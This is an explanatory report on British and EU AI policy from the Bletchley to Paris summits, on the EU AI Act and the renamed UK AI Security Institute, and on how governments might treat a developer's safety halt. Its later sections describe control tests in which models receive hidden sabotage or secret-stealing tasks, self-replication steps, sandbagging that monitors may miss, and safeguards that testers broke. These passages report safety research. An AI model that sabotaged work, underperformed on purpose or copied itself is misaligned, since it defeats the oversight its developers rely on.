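# Britain's and Europe's shift from AI safety to security and competitiveness, and how host governments would receive a developer's halt

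## The institutions, laws and companies involved

The three main aims of AI policy in Britain and the European Union (EU) are safety, security and competitiveness. In 2023 and 2024, British ministers put safety first when they spoke about the most capable models, and the EU passed a law that ties a company's duties to the risk its AI poses. From 2025, Britain and the EU both gave more weight to security and economic growth.

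The shift bears on a decision that belongs to companies. A halt is a developer's own decision, on safety grounds, to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model. Two developers with their main research base in Europe are Google DeepMind, in London, and Mistral AI, in Paris. No halt by either has come to light. How a host government would receive one is therefore a matter of inference from what governments have said and done in other cases. (A host government is the government of the country where a developer has its headquarters or main research base, whoever owns it.)

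At the end of 2024, Britain had an institute that tested frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but no law regulating these models. The EU had an AI law in force, but nobody had to comply with its duties yet. Both companies had voluntarily promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not contain.

### Three aims of AI policy

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. The paper defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI models and systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them.

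"Security" is also used more broadly, as shorthand for national security, meaning the protection of a state and its people against enemies and criminals who use AI as a weapon. Testing whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon serves both safety and security in this sense, because the 2023 definition of safety included deliberate harm. Harms that involve no attacker, such as those from a biased recruitment tool, are a concern for safety but not for security.

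Competitiveness is a less precise term. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists global competitiveness among the benefits it expects from AI but doesn't define the term. In practice, the aim is for a country's own firms to build and sell AI that can compete with foreign products, and for the rest of the economy to grow by using AI.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety uses, serves safety by protecting employees and pupils. It doesn't improve security, because it does nothing to stop a thief from copying a model, and it hurts competitiveness by closing a market to European software firms. Other measures serve two aims at once. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a £300 million network of public supercomputers that would raise British capacity thirtyfold. The network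 is industrial policy, but it also serves safety because the government promised its safety researchers priority on the machines.

### Bletchley, AISI and Seoul

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration was backed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or a failure of human control. It places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers. It also states that countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so governments were already interested in growth in 2023.

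A smaller meeting on the second day dealt with testing. Ten countries and the EU took part, as did Google DeepMind and Mistral, but China did not. According to the chair's record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluators test frontier models "developed within their countries" before and after release. That wording gives Britain a part in testing any frontier models Google DeepMind develops in London, even though an American company owns the lab.

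Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. It opened on the last day of the summit. The government built it out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team it had announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. The Taskforce had also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen British AI capability. Those jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so different people tested models and promoted the industry.

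AISI's first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- the help a model gives to people who want to commit cybercrime or acquire weapons
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
- loss of control, where a model might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is not a regulator. The UK government wrote that AISI would not designate any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its work depends on pre-deployment access, meaning that developers let it test models before release. They give this access voluntarily. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to it at Bletchley had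 yet to provide it by late April 2024. On its first anniversary, the institute described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, and under its present name it still lists testing before public release among its main tasks. AISI could therefore advise ministers on whether a developer's reason for a halt looked sound, provided the developer gave it access, but it could not order or end a halt.

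Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to a set of voluntary promises there. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" and Mistral AI among the signatories.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds, the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it will keep its models below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model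 or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework setting this out before the next summit, in France.

This promise to halt is loose because each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the British government had chosen to lead an international report on AI risks, welcomed the commitment to halt and said regulation would have to accompany it.

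The Seoul commitments give governments only an advisory role in setting a company's thresholds, and only the company's "home government" has that role, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That is France for Mistral and the United States for Google. Britain therefore has no formal say over Google DeepMind's thresholds, although it has a claim to test the lab's models under the Bletchley statement, which goes by where a model is developed.

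Ministers supported the idea at the time. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, Donelan spoke of companies setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The EU and ministers from 27 countries, including France and Germany, agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had adopted a more general text, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.

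So by the end of 2024 the host governments had endorsed, in advance, a company's refusal to release a model in extreme cases. This is fairly weak evidence of how they would respond to a real halt. They gave up nothing by endorsing refusals when no company was refusing anything, and Donelan belonged to a Conservative government that left office in July 2024. The company commitments also don't specify how a government would treat a developer that kept them.

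### The AI Act

The EU chose binding law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The first purpose stated in Article 1 is to improve the working of the internal market. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most carry no new duties. The table below gives the categories that do, with the start dates in the original law, as the European Commission describes them. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since changed the dates for high-risk systems.

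| Category | Examples | Main rules | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban, in some cases with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | AI for recruitment, lending or border control; safety components of regulated products | Assessment before sale, risk management, human oversight, registration | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for regulated products |
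| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure to users or viewers | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Large generative models usable for many tasks | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most advanced general-purpose models | The duties above, plus risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

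Systemic risk is the category closest to the concerns of Bletchley. The Commission's examples include models that could enable chemical or biological attacks, enable large-scale cyberattacks or escape human control. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does when

training computation > 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

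A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total used in training a model. A model above the threshold is only presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier. Its developer can try to persuade the Commission that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the tier because of its capabilities or impact. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 10²³ FLOP as the Commission's usual threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

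National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, including those of the French company Mistral. The Commission can fine providers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

These duties apply when a company puts a model on the market or into use. The EU AI Act does not cover research and development before release. Under certain conditions, its recitals (the explanatory preamble) also lift the model duties when a company uses its own model only for internal processes, though they single out systemic-risk models because of the damage those could do. None of the rules requires a company to release a model or keep training one. A developer that halted would break no duty in the table, and the Commission would have no power under the Act to make it resume.

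### Google DeepMind and Mistral

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Google merged the lab with its own research unit, Google Brain, in April 2023. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models and is a subsidiary of Google's American parent company, Alphabet, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*.

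Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive in August 2026, in a restructuring that moved its management closer to Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the change followed model delays and the exits of several prominent staff. He became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis still works in London and advises the British government on AI, so ministers have a familiar contact at the lab. But he no longer runs it day to day, and Alphabet, in California, probably has the authority to begin or end a halt.

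Mistral AI is based in Paris and has no parent company, so its management could decide on a halt without asking an owner abroad. The French government is both its host government and its home government, as the Seoul commitments use that term. Germany would be involved as an EU member state with a vote on EU law, not as a host.

Mistral's Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability, so the company could release or withhold a model that trailed the leaders without breaking them. The same model could still fall in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, because the Act's threshold is a fixed amount of computation.

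### Kinds of halt and kinds of response

The mildest halt is a *delayed release*, in which the developer keeps a finished model from customers until it has dealt with some risk. Staff may continue to use the model unless the halt covers internal use. This is the easiest halt for a government to check, because a body such as AISI can examine the finished model if the developer grants access.

In a *pause in training*, the developer stops or postpones the computation that would produce its next model. Customers keep the products they have and lose only the improvement they expected. Outsiders may have no finished model to test, so they rely more on what the company tells them. The longer the pause lasts, the more it hurts the developer, because competitors carry on.

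*Withdrawal from frontier work* means the developer stops building the most capable models, permanently or with no return date, though it may still sell smaller ones. The host country could then lose a capability, and perhaps the researchers who provide it. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a particular model in extreme circumstances, but they did not promise to leave the field.

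In each case the reason has to be safety, so the delays Nolan reported at Google DeepMind would count as halts only if safety concerns had caused them. A government might well doubt a company's explanation, because a developer that has fallen behind has a motive to present a commercial delay as a safety measure.

A host government has four responses open to it:

- It can *endorse* the halt, by backing the decision in public and perhaps offering technical help or urging other developers to do the same.
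- It can *tolerate* the halt, treating it as the company's own affair and applying no pressure. Public silence is poor evidence of this, because ministers may be pressing the company in private.
- It can *press for resumption*, through public criticism or private requests, or by using public contracts, subsidies and promises of lighter regulation as leverage.
- It can *fund a replacement*, paying another developer or a public project to supply what the halted company would have supplied.

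A government can combine some of these. Ministers might praise a lab's caution and, in the same month, pay a competitor to continue similar work. The spending would be better evidence of their priorities than the praise.

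## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France held the third summit in the Bletchley series at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers replaced "Safety" in the Bletchley summit's title with "Action". President Emmanuel Macron used the event to attract investment in French AI, so Mistral's host government was promoting the company's growth at a meeting that was also due to discuss the risks of frontier models.

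### The thresholds expected after Seoul

Ministers at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They had in mind models that could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight.

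Shared thresholds would have made a halt easier to judge, because the developer could have pointed to a limit its host government had helped to set, and officials could have checked the model against it. Without them, officials have only the developer's own threshold to use.

The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and its declaration set no new date for them. The ministers had spoken only of an "ambition", so nobody broke a firm promise. Governments did have a common summary of the evidence when they met, because Yoshua Bengio's team had published the final version of the international scientific report on AI risks in January 2025.

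### The declaration

The summit's declaration is a short text about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed on the day, about twice as many as at Bletchley. China, France and India signed, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign, though both had backed the Bletchley text.

The signatories dealt with safety briefly. They listed open, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy AI among their aims, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to reliable information. They also "noted" the voluntary commitments from those summits, including the companies' Seoul promise to halt in extreme cases. In diplomatic language, noting a commitment is weaker than endorsing it.

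The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, has a separate passage on frontier AI. In it, governments wrote that nobody fully understood what these models could do, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The Paris declaration has no such passage and no warning about catastrophic harm or loss of control. It covers energy use, jobs, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries.

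The Bletchley Declaration had already covered some of these subjects, including employment, sustainable development and the digital divide, and it also addressed catastrophic risk. So the wider agenda in Paris doesn't by itself explain why the passage on frontier AI disappeared.

The declaration created no legal duties. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the EU's endorsement as "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). Every member state's delegation voted in favour. No government promised to test models, set thresholds or pass a law, and none said how it would treat a developer that halted. The practical results were mostly new bodies, such as an observatory for AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI.

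### The case for a wider agenda, and the criticism

The organisers wanted to bring in more countries and more subjects. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*, the foreign ministry's description of the event, presents it as building on Bletchley and Seoul while working towards sustainable AI that serves the public interest. About 30 countries and international institutions sat on the steering committee. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* adds a national interest, calling for AI that would "preserve our sovereignty".

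The summit's working group on governance also took a broad approach. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, reports that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The co-chairs wanted to find consensus across the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item among several. A reasonable argument for this breadth is that AI already affects workers and public services in countries that will never develop a frontier model, and those countries had little reason to attend a meeting about frontier models alone. But a text that 58 countries can sign is unlikely to contain a demanding position on anything, and most of the signatories have no frontier developer to supervise.

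Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February. He thought AI systems might match a country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly for that. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks and the economic disruption it would cause. He was therefore asking for more than caution, because keeping democracies ahead is a reason for their developers to move quickly. That goal would also count against a halt by a company in London or Paris.

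The French newsletter cafetech argued in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that a summit officially meant to serve the general interest had become a campaign to promote France. The investment announcements give this criticism some support.

### The investment pledges

On 9 February, the evening before the summit opened, Macron went on television to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Piquard reported in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* that Macron called the investment France's equivalent of Stargate, a private American plan to build data centres. The projects included a data centre for Mistral.

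Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a total of €200 billion for the EU. The table below shows where the money in each announcement was to come from.

| Announcement | Sum | Where the money comes from | New public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| French investment total | €109 billion | French and foreign private investors | None in this figure |
| European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | Pledges from AI providers, investors and industry | None in this figure |
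| InvestAI, the Commission's addition | €50 billion | At first, existing EU programmes; member states may contribute | No amount given |
| Fund for AI gigafactories, part of InvestAI | €20 billion | Public and private investors, with the EU budget absorbing some of the risk | No amount given |
| AI factories, a programme already under way | €10 billion | The EU and its member states | Public, but not new |

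Private investors were therefore to supply all of the French total and three quarters of the EU's. The two totals may overlap, because Mistral's data centre is among the French projects and Foo's *EU's AI push to get $51.6bln boost, EU's von der Leyen says* lists Mistral as a member of the Champions Initiative.

The amount of public money behind the remaining €50 billion is harder to determine, because the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) doesn't break that sum down. It names the research programme Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme among the first sources. The Commission had already set that money aside, so using it for AI would redirect public spending without increasing it.

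The gigafactories bear most directly on a halt. The Commission planned four of these computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to train very large models. A government that wanted to replace a halted developer would need computing power on this scale. Publicly supported centres could provide it, but in February 2025 they were still only planned.

### Macron and von der Leyen on rules

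Macron wanted faster procedures and simpler rules, but he also defended some regulation. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors on 10 February that Europe was too slow and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He promised to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline. He said France had 35 sites ready and surplus nuclear electricity, and he urged European companies to buy European AI. He cited Mistral's agreement with Peugeot and Citroën as an example of the cooperation he wanted.

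In the same speech he said France would go on defending copyright and protecting children and teenagers. He left "smart regulation" for the next day's meeting of heads of state and government. He wasn't asking for deregulation across the board, but the limits he named concern creative work and the people who use AI products. Macron didn't mention catastrophic risk or say that a developer might have good reason to hold back a model. The speech suggests he would defend a rule protecting authors or children, but it gives little indication of how he would react if Mistral stopped training on safety grounds.

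Von der Leyen was more explicit about safety. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she called the Paris meeting the third summit "on AI safety", although its organisers had dropped the word from the title. She defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and argued that safety was good for business because people have to trust AI before they will use it. She also promised to cut red tape, though she named no rule that she wanted to remove, and the EU followed through by amending the Act in 2026.

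She also rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race to the United States and China. She wanted Europe to concentrate on using AI in industry, where it had data and expertise. With that strategy, a pause in frontier training would harm Europe less than it would harm a country that staked everything on having the best model. But she wanted the gigafactories to train very large models, so the Commission hadn't given up on the frontier.

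### Vance's argument against "excessive regulation"

JD Vance, the American vice president, said at the start of his speech on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

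Vance began with the benefits of AI, which he compared to the steam engine, and said that too much regulation would discourage the people who had to take risks to develop it. He thought small companies would suffer most. As an example, he cited the EU's data protection law, which had led some firms to block European users because complying cost too much. Large companies, he argued, could afford the rules and might even want them. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company.

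If Google DeepMind stopped training and asked ministers to make its competitors stop too, a critic could use Vance's argument to say that the lab was protecting its position. The argument is weaker against a company that halts alone and asks for nothing, because that company falls behind its competitors. Vance was attacking government rules and didn't discuss a company's own decision to stop. But he complained that conferences on new technology were too "risk averse" and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

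He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said the United States would not accept. This matters for Britain because Google DeepMind has an American owner. A British law restricting the lab could cause a dispute with Washington, whereas a voluntary halt by the lab would not.

Vance did support some safeguards. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states. Macron, by contrast, had said the day before that he wanted to work with both the United States and China.

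American policy groups disagreed about the speech. In Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that companies buying AI need safeguards to trust it, particularly when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, replied that the EU's rules had held back investment in its AI industry. They were arguing mainly about AI in everyday use, which is also where Vance's objection to compliance costs is strongest, since many small firms sell such products but only a few large companies can afford to train frontier models.

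### Britain's refusal to sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It said it didn't sign because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with the harder questions AI raises for national security. Britain did join separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

Because the United States also refused, many people concluded that Britain was following Washington. Britain had reasons to do so, since AISI relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models, most leading developers were American, and the new American administration had just threatened governments that restricted them. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson denied the link and said he did not know why the United States had refused.

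Vance wanted less regulation, while Britain complained that the declaration was too vague about how governance would work. That complaint is not very convincing on its own, because Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also left countries to choose their own rules. But a Conservative government signed that text, and Starmer's Labour government may have wanted something more specific.

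The security objection fits the texts better. The Bletchley signatories had named cyberattacks and biotechnology as particular dangers, and the Paris signatories dropped both. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It can hardly have planned the change in three days, so its concern with security probably came before Vance's speech. The declaration was also circulating before the speech. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU member states had a version by 7 February, and Britain had probably seen one by then.

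None of this rules out American influence. Vance also talked about national security, so a British objection on those grounds was unlikely to offend him, and the American refusal made Britain's less conspicuous. Most plausibly, Britain had a real objection to the text, and Washington's position made it easier to act on. The public record does not show whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

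The security objection is the more useful evidence of how the government would respond to a halt by Google DeepMind. A government that found the declaration too weak on national security would probably take a halt seriously if the lab had found that its model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The refusal is much weaker evidence of how ministers would respond if the lab stopped because of bias, or because it feared losing control of a model with no attacker involved.

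## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the end of the Paris summit, whose declaration Britain did not sign. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In the press release, he said the institute's work "won't change", but the release also described a "reset" that would bring in a new team, strengthen ties to the defence ministry and exclude two subjects from the institute's focus.

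The advice ministers could get during a halt depends partly on whether AISI's work changed along with its name. If AISI had given up its research on loss of control, for example, it could tell them little about a lab that stopped training because a model had begun to resist human oversight.

### The new remit

In its press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said AISI would focus on serious AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI had listed weapons and cybercrime among its concerns since 2023. The new element was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

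AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The UK government had already said in AISI's 2023 founding paper that the institute would draw on defence and national security specialists. It had also argued that only governments could run some tests, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge.

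The press release excluded bias and freedom of speech from AISI's focus. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of such a body. He cited no evidence for this. He said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new methods of reducing discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly.

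These schemes do not fully replace the bias tests planned for AISI in 2023, because a fund for new methods does not give officials access to an unreleased model. AISI probably lost less by dropping freedom of speech, because its founding list of evaluations had not included it.

In the letter, Kyle also made two points that were missing from the press release. He told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer lets others download them. Citing the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He told Parliament the same in a written statement that day. Loss of control therefore remained part of AISI's remit, although the Munich announcement had given only examples of misuse by criminals and other attackers.

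### The growth plan and the Anthropic agreement

Kyle's (2025) written statement, *AI Security Institute*, began with economic growth. Kyle described the purpose of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had launched in January 2025, as creating one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. Matt Clifford, the chair of the government research agency Aria, had drawn up the plan's 50 points. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reported that the Treasury later set aside some £2 billion to carry out the plan in full. That is about eight times what the government planned to spend on AISI over the four years from April 2026, although the two sums may overlap.

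Kyle argued that none of this growth would be possible unless Britain could reduce AI's risks. The press release similarly argued that a stronger institute would raise public confidence and lead more people and businesses to use AI. On this view, safety work is worth paying for because it helps AI spread. Ministers who think this way could defend a short halt over a dangerous model, because a disaster would destroy the confidence they are trying to build. They would find it harder to defend a long halt that left public services and businesses waiting for a product.

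In the same press release, the government announced an agreement that its new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated with Anthropic. The two sides would share ideas about using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would explore how its AI assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. The press release mentions no payment or deadline. The government said it wanted similar agreements with other leading developers.

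Amodei also promised that Anthropic would keep working with AISI on testing. The company was therefore helping the government promote AI while AISI examined the company's models for danger. Later agreements followed the same pattern. AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all included commitments to work with AISI. These commitments help AISI get access, but the agreements also give the government a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies AISI tests.

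### AISI's research before and after

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always" focused on. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also said it had concentrated on security from the start. The 2024 record partly supports them. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes its first published model tests, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. In November 2024 the institute listed the same subjects and added impacts on society. Neither list included bias by name, so bias had lost its prominence before Kyle excluded it.

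But "always" is too strong. Besides the bias tests, the founding paper had suggested research into ways of finding bias in training data. Beaumont also described 2025 as the year AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". He had joined only a few months before, so he had not managed the change himself, but his account is hard to reconcile with Kyle's.

The most detailed evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised in May 2025, three months after the renaming. It lists six areas of risk:

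- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research skills that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots.

AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. Its researchers planned to study harms that can occur without an attacker: people's overreliance on AI, the effect of job losses on economic stability and the market instability that many interacting AI agents could cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* had reported in February that AISI would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, a description that turned out to be far too narrow.

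AISI's grants also continued. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* described a programme for research on AI's risks to society, with £4 million for about 20 projects in its first phase and £8.5 million overall. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, as originally planned.

### Loss of control and alignment

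AISI has two research programmes on AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Alignment research aims to make a system's goals match what people intend. Control research aims to prevent harm even if alignment fails, for example by limiting what a system can access or using a second model to monitor it.

The control team concentrates on AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, where a model may have access to sensitive code. Its researchers build copies of a developer's software and give a model a legitimate job along with a hidden harmful task, such as stealing the company's secrets or sabotaging its safety research. They test whether the monitoring catches the harmful task. If a lab halted internal use of a model, AISI could use this research to test whether the lab's precautions would have worked.

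The alignment team started with honesty because it reasoned that a deceptive system could hide its other faults. The researchers first try to prove mathematically that a system will have a certain property, such as honesty, if its training runs to completion in a particular sense. They then look for experimental evidence that real training gets that far. The agenda applies this work to systems up to and including superintelligence, a very different concern from fraud and computer crime.

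AISI put more money into this field after the renaming. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund whose subjects included human oversight of autonomous systems. When the UK government announced the fund, Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the main open questions in "technical AI safety", though the government had just removed the word "safety" from AISI's name. A larger fund, The Alignment Project, followed later in 2025 and offers researchers up to £1 million each. By February 2026 it had about £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million is more than three times the sum for the programme on risks to society, although £5.6 million came from OpenAI and other companies and governments also contributed.

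### What AISI has found

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of its two years of testing. The table gives some of the results, and the last column shows whether each harm needs an attacker.

| Subject | Finding | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024 | Usually |
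| Biology and chemistry | Models scored up to 60% above PhD-level experts on open-ended questions | Usually |
| Safeguards | Testers got past the safeguards of every system; the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart | Yes |
| Self-replication | Best success rate on simplified tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 | No |
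| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) | No sign of models planning it unprompted in over 2,700 test records | No |
| Persuasion | Larger models changed people's political views more | Not always |
| Emotional reliance | 33% of 2,028 people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | No |

The self-replication tests show how AISI studies loss of control. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), acquire computing power, install the copy and keep it running. AISI tests models on simplified versions of these steps, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. In the third quarter of 2025, the best model scored 84% on acquiring computing power but only 46% on installing the copy. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed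 at the whole process in real conditions.

It was similarly careful about sandbagging. Models could underperform when researchers told them to, and AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The absence of spontaneous cases is therefore only mildly reassuring, because a model might underperform without the monitor detecting it.

The section on society covers persuasion and political information, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure. It has no results on bias or discrimination, so in this respect AISI followed Kyle's instruction.

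The AI Security Institute continued to publish social research in 2026. In June it released RealityTest, which measures in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Later that month it published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", which returned the word "safety" to an official title.

### Staff and money

AISI kept growing. The AI Safety Institute reported 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. According to its *About* page, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in November 2026. One of its two research directors then was Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had joined in 2024 to lead the work on social impacts. AISI tested 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, which suggests a fairly steady pace.

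In October 2025 the science and technology department, DSIT (2025), put AISI's funding at £66 million for that financial year and planned £60 million for each of the next four. The plan amounted to a cut of about 9% before inflation, although DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. AISI's website still listed £66 million a year in November 2026, so the cut may not have happened as planned.

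The government then changed direction on 24 October 2026, when it promised AISI an additional £120 million, as much as it had planned to spend on the institute in two years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the pledge to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

### The arguments over the new name

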